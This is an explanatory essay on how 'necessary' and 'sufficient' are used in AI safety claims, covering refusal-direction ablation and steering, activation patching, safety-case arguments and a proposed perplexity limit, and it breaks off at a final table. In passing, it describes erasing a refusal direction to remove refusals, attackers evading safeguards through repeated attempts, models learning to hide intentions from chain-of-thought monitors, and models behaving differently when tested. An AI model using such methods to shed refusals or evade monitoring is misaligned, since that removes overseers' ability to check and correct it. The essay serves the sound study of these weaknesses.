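# Necessary and Sufficient Conditions in AI Safety Claims

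## What it means for something to be necessary or sufficient

A necessary condition for an outcome is something without which the outcome does not occur, and a sufficient condition is something whose presence brings the outcome about. AI safety researchers often use both terms when discussing a model's parts, its training and the tests it has passed. For example, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examines what makes 13 chat models refuse harmful requests. In each model, the researchers found a single direction, roughly a pattern in the numbers the model computes as it reads, which they described as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

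That sentence makes two claims, with different consequences. If only the first is true, the model cannot refuse without the direction, but the direction alone does not produce refusal. Anyone who can edit the model can then remove its refusals by erasing the direction, while a developer who strengthens the direction may not get more of them. If only the second is true, the developer can make the model refuse at will, but an attacker who erases the direction may not stop the refusals, because something else in the model also leads to refusal. The first claim matters to someone deciding whether to publish the model's weights, the stored numbers that anybody could then alter, and the second matters to someone building a switch that forces a refusal in an emergency.

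### The two conditions in logic

"Condition C is necessary for harm H" means that if H occurs, C is present. "C is sufficient for H" means that if C is present, H occurs. The second conditional swaps the two parts of the first.

Contraposition connects necessity and sufficiency. Under this rule, "if p, then q" is equivalent to "if not q, then not p". The claim that C is necessary for H means "if H, then C", which is therefore equivalent to "if not C, then not H". So the absence of C is sufficient for the absence of H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* reports that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright defined each notion through the other in this way.

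The encyclopedia's example is a locked front door. If the key is necessary to open the door without force, then taking the key away keeps out everyone who is not prepared to break in. Knowing only that the key is sufficient to open the door would not justify that conclusion, since there might be another key. The contrapositive of the sufficiency claim is "if H does not occur, C is absent", which here means that if the door is still shut, nobody has turned the key. This supports a conclusion about C, but it does not help anyone prevent H by removing C.

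The textbook treatment of conditionals gives some odd results. It counts "if p, then q" as false only when p is true and q is false, so any true statement is a necessary condition for any other, and the sun's being made of gas is necessary for elephants' having four legs. Confusion about what depends on what is a bigger problem for safety arguments. "If Audrey wins the race, we will celebrate" makes the celebration a logically necessary condition of her victory, so we can infer from the lack of a celebration that she didn't win. But cancelling the celebration beforehand would not make her lose. The encyclopedia also imagines Solange, whose presence at a seminar reliably goes with its being a good one. She may make the seminar good by what she says, or she may be good at choosing which seminars to attend. Her presence is enough to conclude that the seminar is good in either case, but bringing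 her to a dull seminar would improve it only if what she says is what makes seminars good.

Measurements of a model's internals raise the same difficulty. An internal value that rises whenever the model refuses might cause the refusal or merely accompany it, and observation alone can't show which. Researchers have to change the value and see whether the refusals change, which requires a causal account of necessary and sufficient conditions.

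### Causes that are neither

An ordinary cause can be neither necessary nor sufficient for its effect. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) describes a house fire that investigators trace to a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one too. It was not sufficient either, because nothing would have burned if there had been no flammable material nearby, or if there had been a good sprinkler in the right spot.

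What the investigators mean, on Mackie's account, is that the short-circuit belonged to a set of conditions that together were enough for the fire, and that the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. He called a cause of this kind an INUS condition, from the initials of its description: an Insufficient but Necessary part of something that is itself Unnecessary but Sufficient. As a formula, the fire occurs if and only if

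(A and X) or Y

where A is the short-circuit, X is whatever else had to be in place for the short-circuit to start a fire (inflammable material, no sprinkler), and Y covers all the other ways in which the house could have caught fire. Neither A nor X is enough by itself. To say that A caused this fire is then to say that A and X were there and Y was not. Mackie's summary is that a statement of cause often claims A was necessary and sufficient "in the circumstances", and much turns on those last three words.

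He also named part of the circumstances the causal field, meaning the range of cases that a causal question takes for granted. Someone who asks "What causes influenza?" may want to know why some people get influenza and others do not, or why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill. The virus is the answer to the first question but cannot be the answer to the second, because everyone in the second question's field has been exposed to it.

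Mackie's conditions are either met or not met, and most experimental results are fractions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined graded versions, using counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened had something been different:

- The probability of necessity is the probability that Y would have been absent without X, given that X and Y both occurred.
- The probability of sufficiency is the probability that Y would have occurred with X, given that neither X nor Y occurred.

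These are still the standard definitions, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) starts from them. The part after "given that" is easy to skip, but it limits necessity to cases in which the outcome happened and sufficiency to cases in which it did not.

*Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) applies the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency to a fire that breaks out when someone strikes a match in a room containing oxygen. The fire needs both the match and the oxygen, so each has a probability of necessity of 1. But the match has a much higher probability of sufficiency. Striking a match in a room where nothing is burning starts a fire whenever the room has oxygen, which is nearly always. Supplying oxygen to a room that lacks it starts a fire only if someone happens to be striking a match. Pearl suggested that this difference is why people blame the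 match.

Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* links sufficiency to the presence of an active process that can produce the effect, and necessity to the absence of other processes that could still sustain it. A claim that something is necessary is therefore partly a claim about everything else in the system. One good demonstration can show that a part can produce a behaviour, but showing that nothing else could have produced it is usually much harder.

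### Removing a direction and adding it

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a long list of numbers, several thousand in a large model. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a token's list and the lists for the tokens before it, computes a result from them, and adds that result to the token's list. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for every token that could come next. Here, an activation is the list for one token at one layer while the model processes a particular input.

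Several thousand numbers fix a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. A direction is a line in that space. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions, so that an activation's position along the right line indicates how strongly a concept is present. Researchers usually find a candidate direction by averaging the activations over prompts of one kind, averaging them over prompts of another kind, and subtracting one average from the other.

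Let x be an activation and r a vector of length 1 that points along the direction. The product r·x, which comes from multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, gives the position of x along r. Ablating the direction means removing that component:

x' = x − r(r·x)

Steering means adding some amount α of the direction:

x' = x + αr

As a two-dimensional example, suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), so r·x = 3. Ablation subtracts 3r, which is (1.8, 2.4), and leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose position along r is zero. Steering with α = 2 adds 2r and gives (6.2, 1.6), whose position along r is 5. Ablation sets the position along r to zero whatever it was before, while steering shifts it by a chosen amount, and neither changes the part of x perpendicular to r.

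Ablation tests whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour. The experimenter removes the direction on prompts where the behaviour occurs and counts how often the behaviour stops. Steering tests whether the direction is sufficient. The experimenter adds it on prompts where the behaviour does not occur and counts how often the behaviour starts. These tests closely match Pearl's definitions, including the "given that" clauses. Steering a model toward refusal on a prompt it already refuses would not test sufficiency.

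Both operations can give misleading results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. A direction might have a value of 3 on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones, in which case setting it to zero would put the model in a state that it never enters in ordinary use. If the behaviour then stops, the direction may have been necessary for it, or the change may have disrupted the model in some other way. They consider it slightly more principled to substitute the average value over a dataset. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, includes the same warning about setting activations to zero. Steering can mislead because the experimenter chooses α, and a large enough α can produce behaviour that the direction would never produce at the strengths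 it reaches in normal use.

### Two toy circuits

A tiny circuit has two parts, A and B, each either on or off, and one output. In the first version, the output is on if A or B is on. In the second, it is on only if both are on.

| | Output = A or B | Output = A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts on, switch A off | output stays on | output goes off |
| Both parts off, switch A on | output comes on | output stays off |
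| What A is | sufficient, not necessary | necessary, not sufficient |

B behaves the same way as A. An experimenter who only removed parts, one at a time, would conclude that neither A nor B matters in the first circuit, even though together they produce all of its output. Switching both off at once would correct the mistake. An experimenter who only added parts, one at a time, would wrongly conclude the same about the second circuit.

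The answer also depends on how often the parts are on. Suppose that, over ordinary inputs, each part is on half the time, independently of the other. In the "or" circuit, A's probability of sufficiency is 1. Its probability of necessity is one half, because B is off on half of the inputs where A is on, and only then does the output depend on A. In the "and" circuit, A's probability of sufficiency is one half and its probability of necessity is 1. Now suppose the two parts of the "and" circuit always go on and off together. Switching A on for every input gives an output on half of them, those where B was already on. Yet A's probability of sufficiency is zero, because B was off wherever the output was off, so switching on A alone would not have produced an output. Pearl used a version of this case, with matches and oxygen, to show that the average effect of an intervention can differ from the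 probability of sufficiency.

Mackie's formula gives a third circuit, (A and X) or Y, which should worry readers of safety claims most. In general, A is neither necessary nor sufficient for this circuit's output. But if every prompt in an experiment happens to have X on and Y off, removing A stops the output, and adding A where it was missing starts it. The experimenter then reports that A is necessary and sufficient. This is true for those prompts, but when Y is on, the output occurs even without A, so A is not necessary.

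Researchers often test parts of real models by activation patching, which means copying activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. Copying an activation between these runs therefore changes the model's information about the landmark and leaves the rest of its processing almost unchanged. The prompt that shows the behaviour is called clean, and the altered prompt is called corrupted. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, to show which are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, to show which are sufficient to restore it.

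For the toy circuits, Heimersheim and Nanda add a third component, C, which reads A and B and is the only one connected to the output. In the "and" circuit, noising finds all three components, while denoising finds only C, because restoring A still leaves B corrupted. In the "or" circuit, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, agrees in its main text, but one of its figure captions swaps the two methods. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar slip in their paragraph on the "or" circuit, writing "denoising" for "noising", so even people who know the difference mix the two up. They compare the "or" circuit to backup components, parts of a model that take over when another part fails.

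Denoising can also show a part to be sufficient merely because it comes late, which they illustrate with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Noising picks out the early component, the neuron and both words, but denoising picks out only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already contains the result of everything before it. In the extreme, copying in everything the last layer computes would restore any behaviour without explaining it.

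### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment on a refusal direction, a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful prompts. After the experimenter ablates the direction, it refuses 12. The model also refuses 3 of 100 harmless prompts, and it refuses 95 after the experimenter steers the model with the direction.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give formulas for turning such totals into the two probabilities. Let p₁ be the rate of refusal with the direction and p₀ the rate without it. Then

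probability of necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

probability of sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

For the harmful prompts, p₁ is 0.98 and p₀ is 0.12, so the direction was necessary for 86 of the 98 refusals, or 88%. For the harmless prompts, p₁ is 0.95 and p₀ is 0.03, so the direction was sufficient on 92 of the 97 prompts the model had answered, or 95%.

Both formulas assume that no prompt flips the other way. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention," meaning that exposure to a risk factor never protects anybody. Here, it means that adding the direction never turns a refusal into an answer, and removing it never turns an answer into a refusal. If the assumption is wrong, the totals give only a range for each figure. The 12 harmful prompts that the model refuses after ablation might include the 2 that it answered before. Then only 10 of the original refusals remained, and the direction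 was necessary for 88 of the 98. The 5 harmless prompts that the model still answers after steering might include the 3 it used to refuse, which would raise the figure for sufficiency to 95 of 97. The true figure for necessity therefore lies between 86 and 88 of 98, and the one for sufficiency between 92 and 95 of 97. These ranges are narrow because the invented effects are large, and weaker effects would make them much wider.

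Tian and Pearl needed the assumption because they had people in mind, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. If a language model always picks the most probable token, an experimenter can run each prompt with and without the direction and record which outputs flipped and which way. Publishing only the totals before and after omits this information.

The 88% describes harmful prompts and the 95% describes harmless ones, a difference that no formula can remove. The steering test does not show whether the direction would be enough by itself on a harmful prompt, where the model's activations also carry much other information about the request. The ablation test does not cover the 3 harmless prompts that the model refused from the start, and those refusals may have come about in some other way. If the results are pooled, Tian and Pearl's equations put the share of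 prompts that respond to the direction both ways at 178 out of 200, or 89%, under the same no-flip assumption. But the experimenter chose to make that population half harmful and half harmless, and another mixture would give a different number. Pooling also makes the substantial assumption that the direction as it arises naturally on a harmful prompt is the same cause as the dose that the experimenter adds to a harmless one.

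### The dispute in biology

Biologists have argued for some time about the phrase "necessary and sufficient", which appears in about 3,500 papers a year across genetics, cell biology and neuroscience, according to Nature's *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018). Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, call the way biologists use it a misapplication of formal logic. For instance, a fruit fly needs the gene *eyeless* to develop a retina, and biologists often describe the gene as necessary and sufficient for one. Taken literally, that would mean a retina develops wherever *eyeless* is present, which is false because other genes are also required.

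Their complaint about "sufficient" is more serious. In a passage quoted in Neurocritic's *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018), they accept that activating a single neuron may be enough to trigger an effect in an experiment, but deny that it is enough to carry out the whole effect. They prefer "indispensable and inducing", but think it would be better still to drop the catchphrases and state the limits of what each experiment suggests.

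The Yoshiharas also argue that the strict phrase has done damage. *The command neuron concept* proposed defining a command neuron as one that is both necessary and sufficient for starting a given behaviour, which resembles the idea of a single direction that starts refusals. The Yoshiharas count only three neurons that meet this definition, one each in the lobster, the sea slug *Aplysia* and the fruit fly. The Mauthner cell, which is responsible for a fast escape reflex in fishes and amphibians, does not meet it, and the Yoshiharas think cases like this made the concept less credible.

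*A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* (Anderson and Sternberg, 2019) defends the phrase, arguing that geneticists use it to summarise two experiments, not to define anything. A gene is necessary for a process if disabling the gene stops the process. It is sufficient if extra activity of the gene makes the process happen in excess, or at a time or place where it normally would not. No biologist takes "sufficient" to mean that the DNA could produce the process alone in a test tube of water. On whether a necessary part may be trivial, the paper compares fuel with the accelerator pedal. A car needs both to run, but pressing the pedal harder makes it go faster, while adding more fuel to the tank does not. An experimenter therefore has to add as well as remove to tell them apart.

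Anderson and Sternberg concede one point that applies directly to AI models. In genetics the two experiments manipulate the same gene, but in neuroscience they usually manipulate a population of neurons, and the neurons whose activation triggers a behaviour need not be the ones whose silencing stops it. In that case, Anderson and Sternberg would say "necessary and also sufficient, as a population". Arditi and colleagues erased their direction at every layer and every token but added it at only one layer. Their claims of necessity and sufficiency therefore rest on interventions that differ in extent, as well as on different prompts.

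Anderson and Sternberg seem to have the better case where specialists are talking to one another, because a geneticist who reads "necessary and sufficient" knows which two experiments to look for. But people who use claims about AI safety reason from "C is necessary for the harm" to "remove C and the harm cannot happen", which geneticists rarely do with their own claims. That conclusion does not follow, because the shorthand means only that removing C stopped something under the conditions of one experiment. The Yoshiharas' advice to spell out the limits is therefore safer for readers who mean to rely on the result.

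### What every claim has to specify

The limits that need spelling out are the inputs, the intervention and whatever the experimenter held fixed.

The inputs come first because necessity and sufficiency both hold over a range of cases. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patching result applies only to the prompts tested, not to the model's behaviour on others. Neuroscientists have learned to read negative results with the same caution. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* argues that when a behaviour survives the loss of a brain area, this shows only that the area is dispensable under a defined set of conditions, not that it is irrelevant. Its example is the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Several studies had found that animals could retrieve memories without it, yet it proved able to trigger retrieval.

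Specifying the intervention means saying what the experimenter removed or added, where in the model, and how much. Setting an activation's component along a direction to zero, setting it to its average, and replacing it with its value from another prompt are different experiments. Adding a small amount of a direction is also a different experiment from adding a large amount. A behaviour that persists under one of these interventions may disappear under another.

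The last item is the hardest to write down because it includes everything that stayed the same: the model's other components, its weights, the system prompt, and the method of choosing each token. These are the X and Y of Mackie's formula. Grace Lindsay writes in *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study...*, an essay in The Transmitter, that "Sufficiency is always a conditional claim". Necessity is conditional too, because something is necessary only if nothing else could have taken its place.

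For the invented model, a claim that met all three demands would read something like this: "On these 100 harmful prompts, with the weights and instructions unchanged, erasing r at every layer stopped 86 of 98 refusals. On these 100 harmless prompts, adding r at one layer in the stated amount produced 92 refusals where there had been none." This is clumsier than "necessary and sufficient", and it leaves open what happens if someone later retrains the model.

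## Which condition each kind of safety argument needs

When developers argue that a model is safe, the argument usually depends on some condition being necessary or sufficient, and they often leave that assumption unstated. A safety case is meant to make the assumption explicit. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases.

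At least one AI developer wants to adopt safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any further reinforcement learning on the most advanced models, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. The company was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

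A safety case can combine several kinds of argument. Five are common, and they don't all need the same condition.

### Inability

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, gave the name "inability" to the argument that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. It has two premises:

- Capability C is necessary for the harm, by every route through which the model could contribute to it.
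- The model lacks C.

If both premises are true, the harm cannot come about through the model. But the condition "by every route" is hard to meet. Suppose the harm is an attack with a pathogen, and C is the ability to design a new one. A model without that ability might still help somebody obtain a known pathogen, or work out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. The harm could then come about through the model even though the second premise is true.

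*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) shows what an inability argument about cyberattacks would look like. The developer lists risk models, which are accounts of how the AI model could lead to harm, and derives proxy tasks from each one to stand in for the real attack. The developer then decides how to test the model on these tasks and reports the results. The list of risk models supports the first premise, since any route missing from it goes untested. The tasks and results support the second premise.

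Failing a proxy task shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if every model with that ability could do the task. Easy tasks are therefore better proxies than hard ones. A model that fails to break into a heavily defended network might still break into a badly defended one, which may be all that an attacker wants. Failure on the badly defended network rules out much more. Success there would not prove the model dangerous, but the developer could no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability, and would need a different argument.

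Many developers may be close to that point. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, notes that companies justify releasing models partly "by pointing to upper bounds on the risk", and argues that the benchmarks that can support such bounds are running out. One remedy it considers is testing models on unsolved problems. These would help to rank strong models, but they are poor proxies for harm. Hardly any attacks require solving an open problem in mathematics, so a model's failure to solve one is weak evidence about which attacks it could assist.

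What developers usually offer for inability is a set of low scores. These support the second premise only if the testers made a serious effort at elicitation, meaning that they tried to bring out the most the model can do with good prompts, tools and further training. The first premise tends to rest on the judgement of experts who drew up the list of routes. (Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a way of trying to make the second premise true, and it does nothing for the first.)

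Threat simulations rely less on a list of capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes tests in which novices attempt the main steps of a simulated attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. The testers don't have to decide beforehand which capability matters, because any help the model gives within the simulated steps will raise the success rate of the novices who use it. They do have to choose the steps and the participants, and a null result with novices would be weak evidence about experts.

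### Safeguards

A developer whose model has the dangerous capability may argue that a protection stops anyone from using that capability. The protection could be a filter on requests, training that makes the model refuse, or a rule about who gets an account.

- The safeguard is sufficient to prevent the harm, for a stated range of users and attacks.
- The people who will have access, and the attacks they will try, fall within that range.

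Unless the first premise limits the attacker's skill and time, it is almost certainly false, because a skilled enough attacker with enough time gets past most protections. The second premise can be false even if the first is true. For example, a filter that stops every member of the public does not stop a thief who has copied the weights and runs the model without the filter.

The safeguard does not have to be necessary for preventing harm. If nobody would have used the model for harm anyway, the safeguard was a waste of money, but the conclusion that no harm will occur still holds.

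Developers usually report the share of known attacks that the safeguard blocks. That figure describes individual attempts, but the premise is about people, who can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, somebody who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Better evidence would come from testers who are as skilled and persistent as the people in the stated range and free to invent new attacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) takes this approach. Its hypothetical developer has a red team estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then uses a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how much misuse the extra effort would deter. This supports the claim that the safeguards reduce the risk to a low level, which is weaker than a claim of prevention, but a developer might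 be able to defend it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes "defense in depth", in which models run in isolated environments during research, undergo alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use them, and have protections against misuse and misalignment after release. No single layer has to be sufficient if the layers are sufficient together, which depends heavily on whether they fail against the same attacks. Three layers that each stop 90% of attacks let through one attack in 1,000 if their failures are independent, but one in ten if the same attacks defeat all three. Testing each layer separately would give the same three figures in both cases, so the developer has to attack the whole system at once.

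### Detection

A monitor checks for a signal, such as a phrase in the model's output or a value in its activations, so that someone can step in when it appears.

- The signal is necessary for the harm, so no harm occurs without it.
- Whoever is watching notices the signal and stops the harm in time.

If a safety argument relies on a monitor to catch harmful requests, every harmful request must trigger an alarm, which makes the alarm a necessary condition. People often judge monitors by their false alarm rate, which instead tests whether an alarm is sufficient to show that a request is harmful. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and a million harmless ones. One monitor flags 700 of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Another flags all 1,000 harmful requests and 20,000 harmless ones. Every alarm from the first monitor is correct, compared with about one in 21 from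 the second. But the first misses 300 harmful requests, and a safety argument that relies on it is wrong in those 300 cases. The second misses none, but someone has to review its 21,000 alarms.

The evidence for the first premise is therefore the share of harmful cases in which the signal appears. A developer can measure this share only on harmful cases it has found or made. If it found them with the monitor, the measurement is circular, because the monitor would have missed any cases without the signal.

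"Necessary" can mean here only that the harm never occurs without the signal, whether or not the signal helps cause it. Smoke does not cause fire, but a smoke detector works well as long as every fire gives off smoke. If the signal is a by-product of the harm, an attacker may find a way to cause the harm without it, and so may a training process that penalises the signal. A signal is much harder to avoid when it is part of the process that causes the harm.

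A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and another program can monitor it for signs of bad intent. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) expect some severe harms to require so many steps of reasoning that a model must write the steps down. In their experiments, they made a bad behaviour harder until the model could no longer carry it out without visible reasoning, and the monitor could then detect what the model was doing. Models did learn to hide their intentions, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor. The result supports the claim that visible reasoning is necessary for such behaviour, but the claim may not hold for stronger models. They may be able to do the same reasoning without writing it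 out, so developers would need to repeat the experiment for each new model.

### Passing a test

The argument from testing looks simpler than the others:

- The model passed the test.
- Passing is sufficient evidence of safety, because an unsafe model would have failed.

Test designers often establish a different premise, that a safe model would pass. Suppose testers directly ask a model for bomb-making instructions. Any safe model would decline, so declining is necessary for safety, and a model that complies is unsafe. But a model that declines may still give the instructions to a user who asks for them as part of a story, so passing the test does not show that a model is safe.

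To support the premise the argument needs, testers have to know how unsafe models perform on the test. To find out, researchers can train a model to have a particular hidden fault, give it to testers who do not know what the fault is, and see whether the test reveals it. If the test catches 19 of 20 such models, there is some reason to treat a pass as sufficient evidence of safety, at least for faults similar to the planted ones. There is no such reason if nobody has tried the test on an unsafe model, however many safe-looking models have passed it.

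Developers normally publish a pass rate. A long run of passes puts an upper limit on how often the model fails on inputs like those tested, but that limit does not apply to other inputs, or to a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Credit for a training step

Developers also say that a particular step in training made a model safe.

- The model went through the step and is safe.
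- The step was necessary, so that without it the model would not have been safe.

The second premise is the kind of counterfactual that Pearl's probability of necessity measures. The most direct evidence for it is a second training run that leaves out the step and keeps everything else the same. This can be expensive, and developers usually offer a comparison of the model just before and just after the step instead.

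That comparison can assign credit wrongly when there are several steps. Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmful requests before step A and 95% after it. The developer then applies step B, and the rate stays at 95%. Step A seems to have caused the whole improvement, but B might have raised the rate from 20% to 95% if the developer had applied it first. In that case A was not necessary, because either step was sufficient on its own, as in the "or" circuit.

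Crediting the wrong training step for a model's safety does not make that model less safe, but it may lead the developer to keep or drop the wrong steps when training the next one. Even if the credit is correct, it does not show that the step will make the next model safe. That prediction requires the step to be sufficient in combination with the rest of the new model's training.

### A limit on perplexity

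In late November 2026, OpenAI asked other developers to agree on limits to AI progress. *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, argues for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman and Brockman do not think giving an AI the right goals would be enough. They warn that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits they propose could loosen as safety techniques improve.

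The yardstick they favour comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the long first stage of training, and before reinforcement learning. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really did come next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

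Log-perplexity is also called loss, and lower is better. OpenAI measures it on some of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to resolve open problems in mathematics once it fell to about 0.76. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave the correct token rose from about 37% to about 47%.

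Pachocki chose perplexity because he thinks most other techniques in AI are "harnessing the intelligence" that pretraining produces. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, where Pachocki writes that "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge is by progress on compression". A model that predicts text well can also compress it well. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

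There may be little time to agree on one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and about five months at the later one.

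One way to read the proposal is as an inability argument, with low perplexity in the place of the missing capability:

- Log-perplexity below the limit is necessary for dangerous capability.
- No developer trains a model that goes below the limit.

On this reading, the limit guarantees safety only if the first premise is true. Pachocki's sentence about compression supports only the weaker claim that better compression is the main way new capabilities emerge. That presumably leaves other ways, which a limit on perplexity does not block.

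Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss "an excellent research tool". Kaplan's concern is with loss as the basis for a limit. Loss "does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning", which is where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. To show how much this leaves out, Kaplan sets loss beside an index of general capability that Anthropic calculates. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

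| Model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose, for illustration, that models became dangerous at a score of 145 and that developers had agreed not to go below a log-perplexity of 0.88. The agreement would have permitted o3, which scores above 145, and prohibited GPT-4.5, which scores below it. So a log-perplexity below 0.88 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a score of 145. The limit is unsafe only because the condition is not necessary, which means a model can be dangerous without crossing the limit. Because the condition is also not sufficient, the limit is wasteful and stops a model that would have done no harm.

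Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, according to oaoage, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) goes further and attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 "almost entirely" to what happened after pretraining, because GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older.

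Kaplan's other two objections also bear on necessity. First, a developer can change the measured loss through its choice of training methods and test format. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Second, developers who cannot improve pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief). In Mackie's formula, (A and X) or Y, a limit on A gives developers a reason to work on Y. The limit might therefore make perplexity a poor guide to danger even if it was a good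 one before.

These figures show that reinforcement learning can raise capability a long way while loss stays the same, but not that it can do so indefinitely, so the premise may still hold at the level of capability where danger begins. Each base model, meaning a model straight out of pretraining, may have a capability ceiling that later training can't raise. If the ceiling for base models with perplexity above the limit is below the point where danger begins, low perplexity is necessary for danger after all. Loss has recently fallen fast, at the same time as the run of mathematical results, which fits Pachocki's view that the largest advances depend on better pretraining. The timing doesn't establish that view, because reinforcement learning also advanced over the same period.

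Larsen and colleagues doubt that the ceiling is low enough. They find it plausible that later training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter systems without breaking the limit. Developers could test this directly by applying more and more reinforcement learning and elicitation to a base model they already have and checking whether its dangerous capabilities level off. However, this would mean deliberately making a model as dangerous as possible.

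The two companies' positions are closer than the argument about perplexity suggests. In his post, Pachocki names advances outside pretraining as a problem, as Larsen and colleagues note, and the proposed limits include "other measurements". Kaplan wants to track several things, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. With several measures, crossing any particular limit need not be necessary for danger, as long as every dangerous model would cross at least one. This premise is much easier to defend, though somebody still has to show that the list of measures is complete. OpenAI's September call for safety documents before further reinforcement learning would also cover part of what a perplexity limit misses, if developers treated the documents as a condition of going ahead.

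A limit can be worth having even if it doesn't guarantee safety. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Davidmanheim calls any limit that covers only pretraining "fundamentally insufficient", which amounts to saying that low perplexity is not necessary for danger. Larsen and colleagues accept that the proposal is incomplete but support it because it would slow down one important route and give developers a standard to build on. They seem right, provided that nobody treats compliance as proof of safety and that the shift to reinforcement learning does not cancel the benefit. How much risk the limit removes would depend on how often a model is dangerous only because its perplexity is low, which is what Pearl's graded version of necessity measures.

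Lifting the limit would require a different argument. The milestone Pachocki suggests is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, so the case for going further would rest on detection, and the new signal would have to be necessary for harm. Pachocki also expects current auditing methods to get worse as loss falls, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested. If that is correct, the arguments from detection and testing will be weakest just when developers want to use them to justify exceeding the limit.

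### The five arguments compared

A perplexity limit belongs in the first row, with low perplexity as the capability that the model lacks.

| Argument | Condition needed | Evidence needed |
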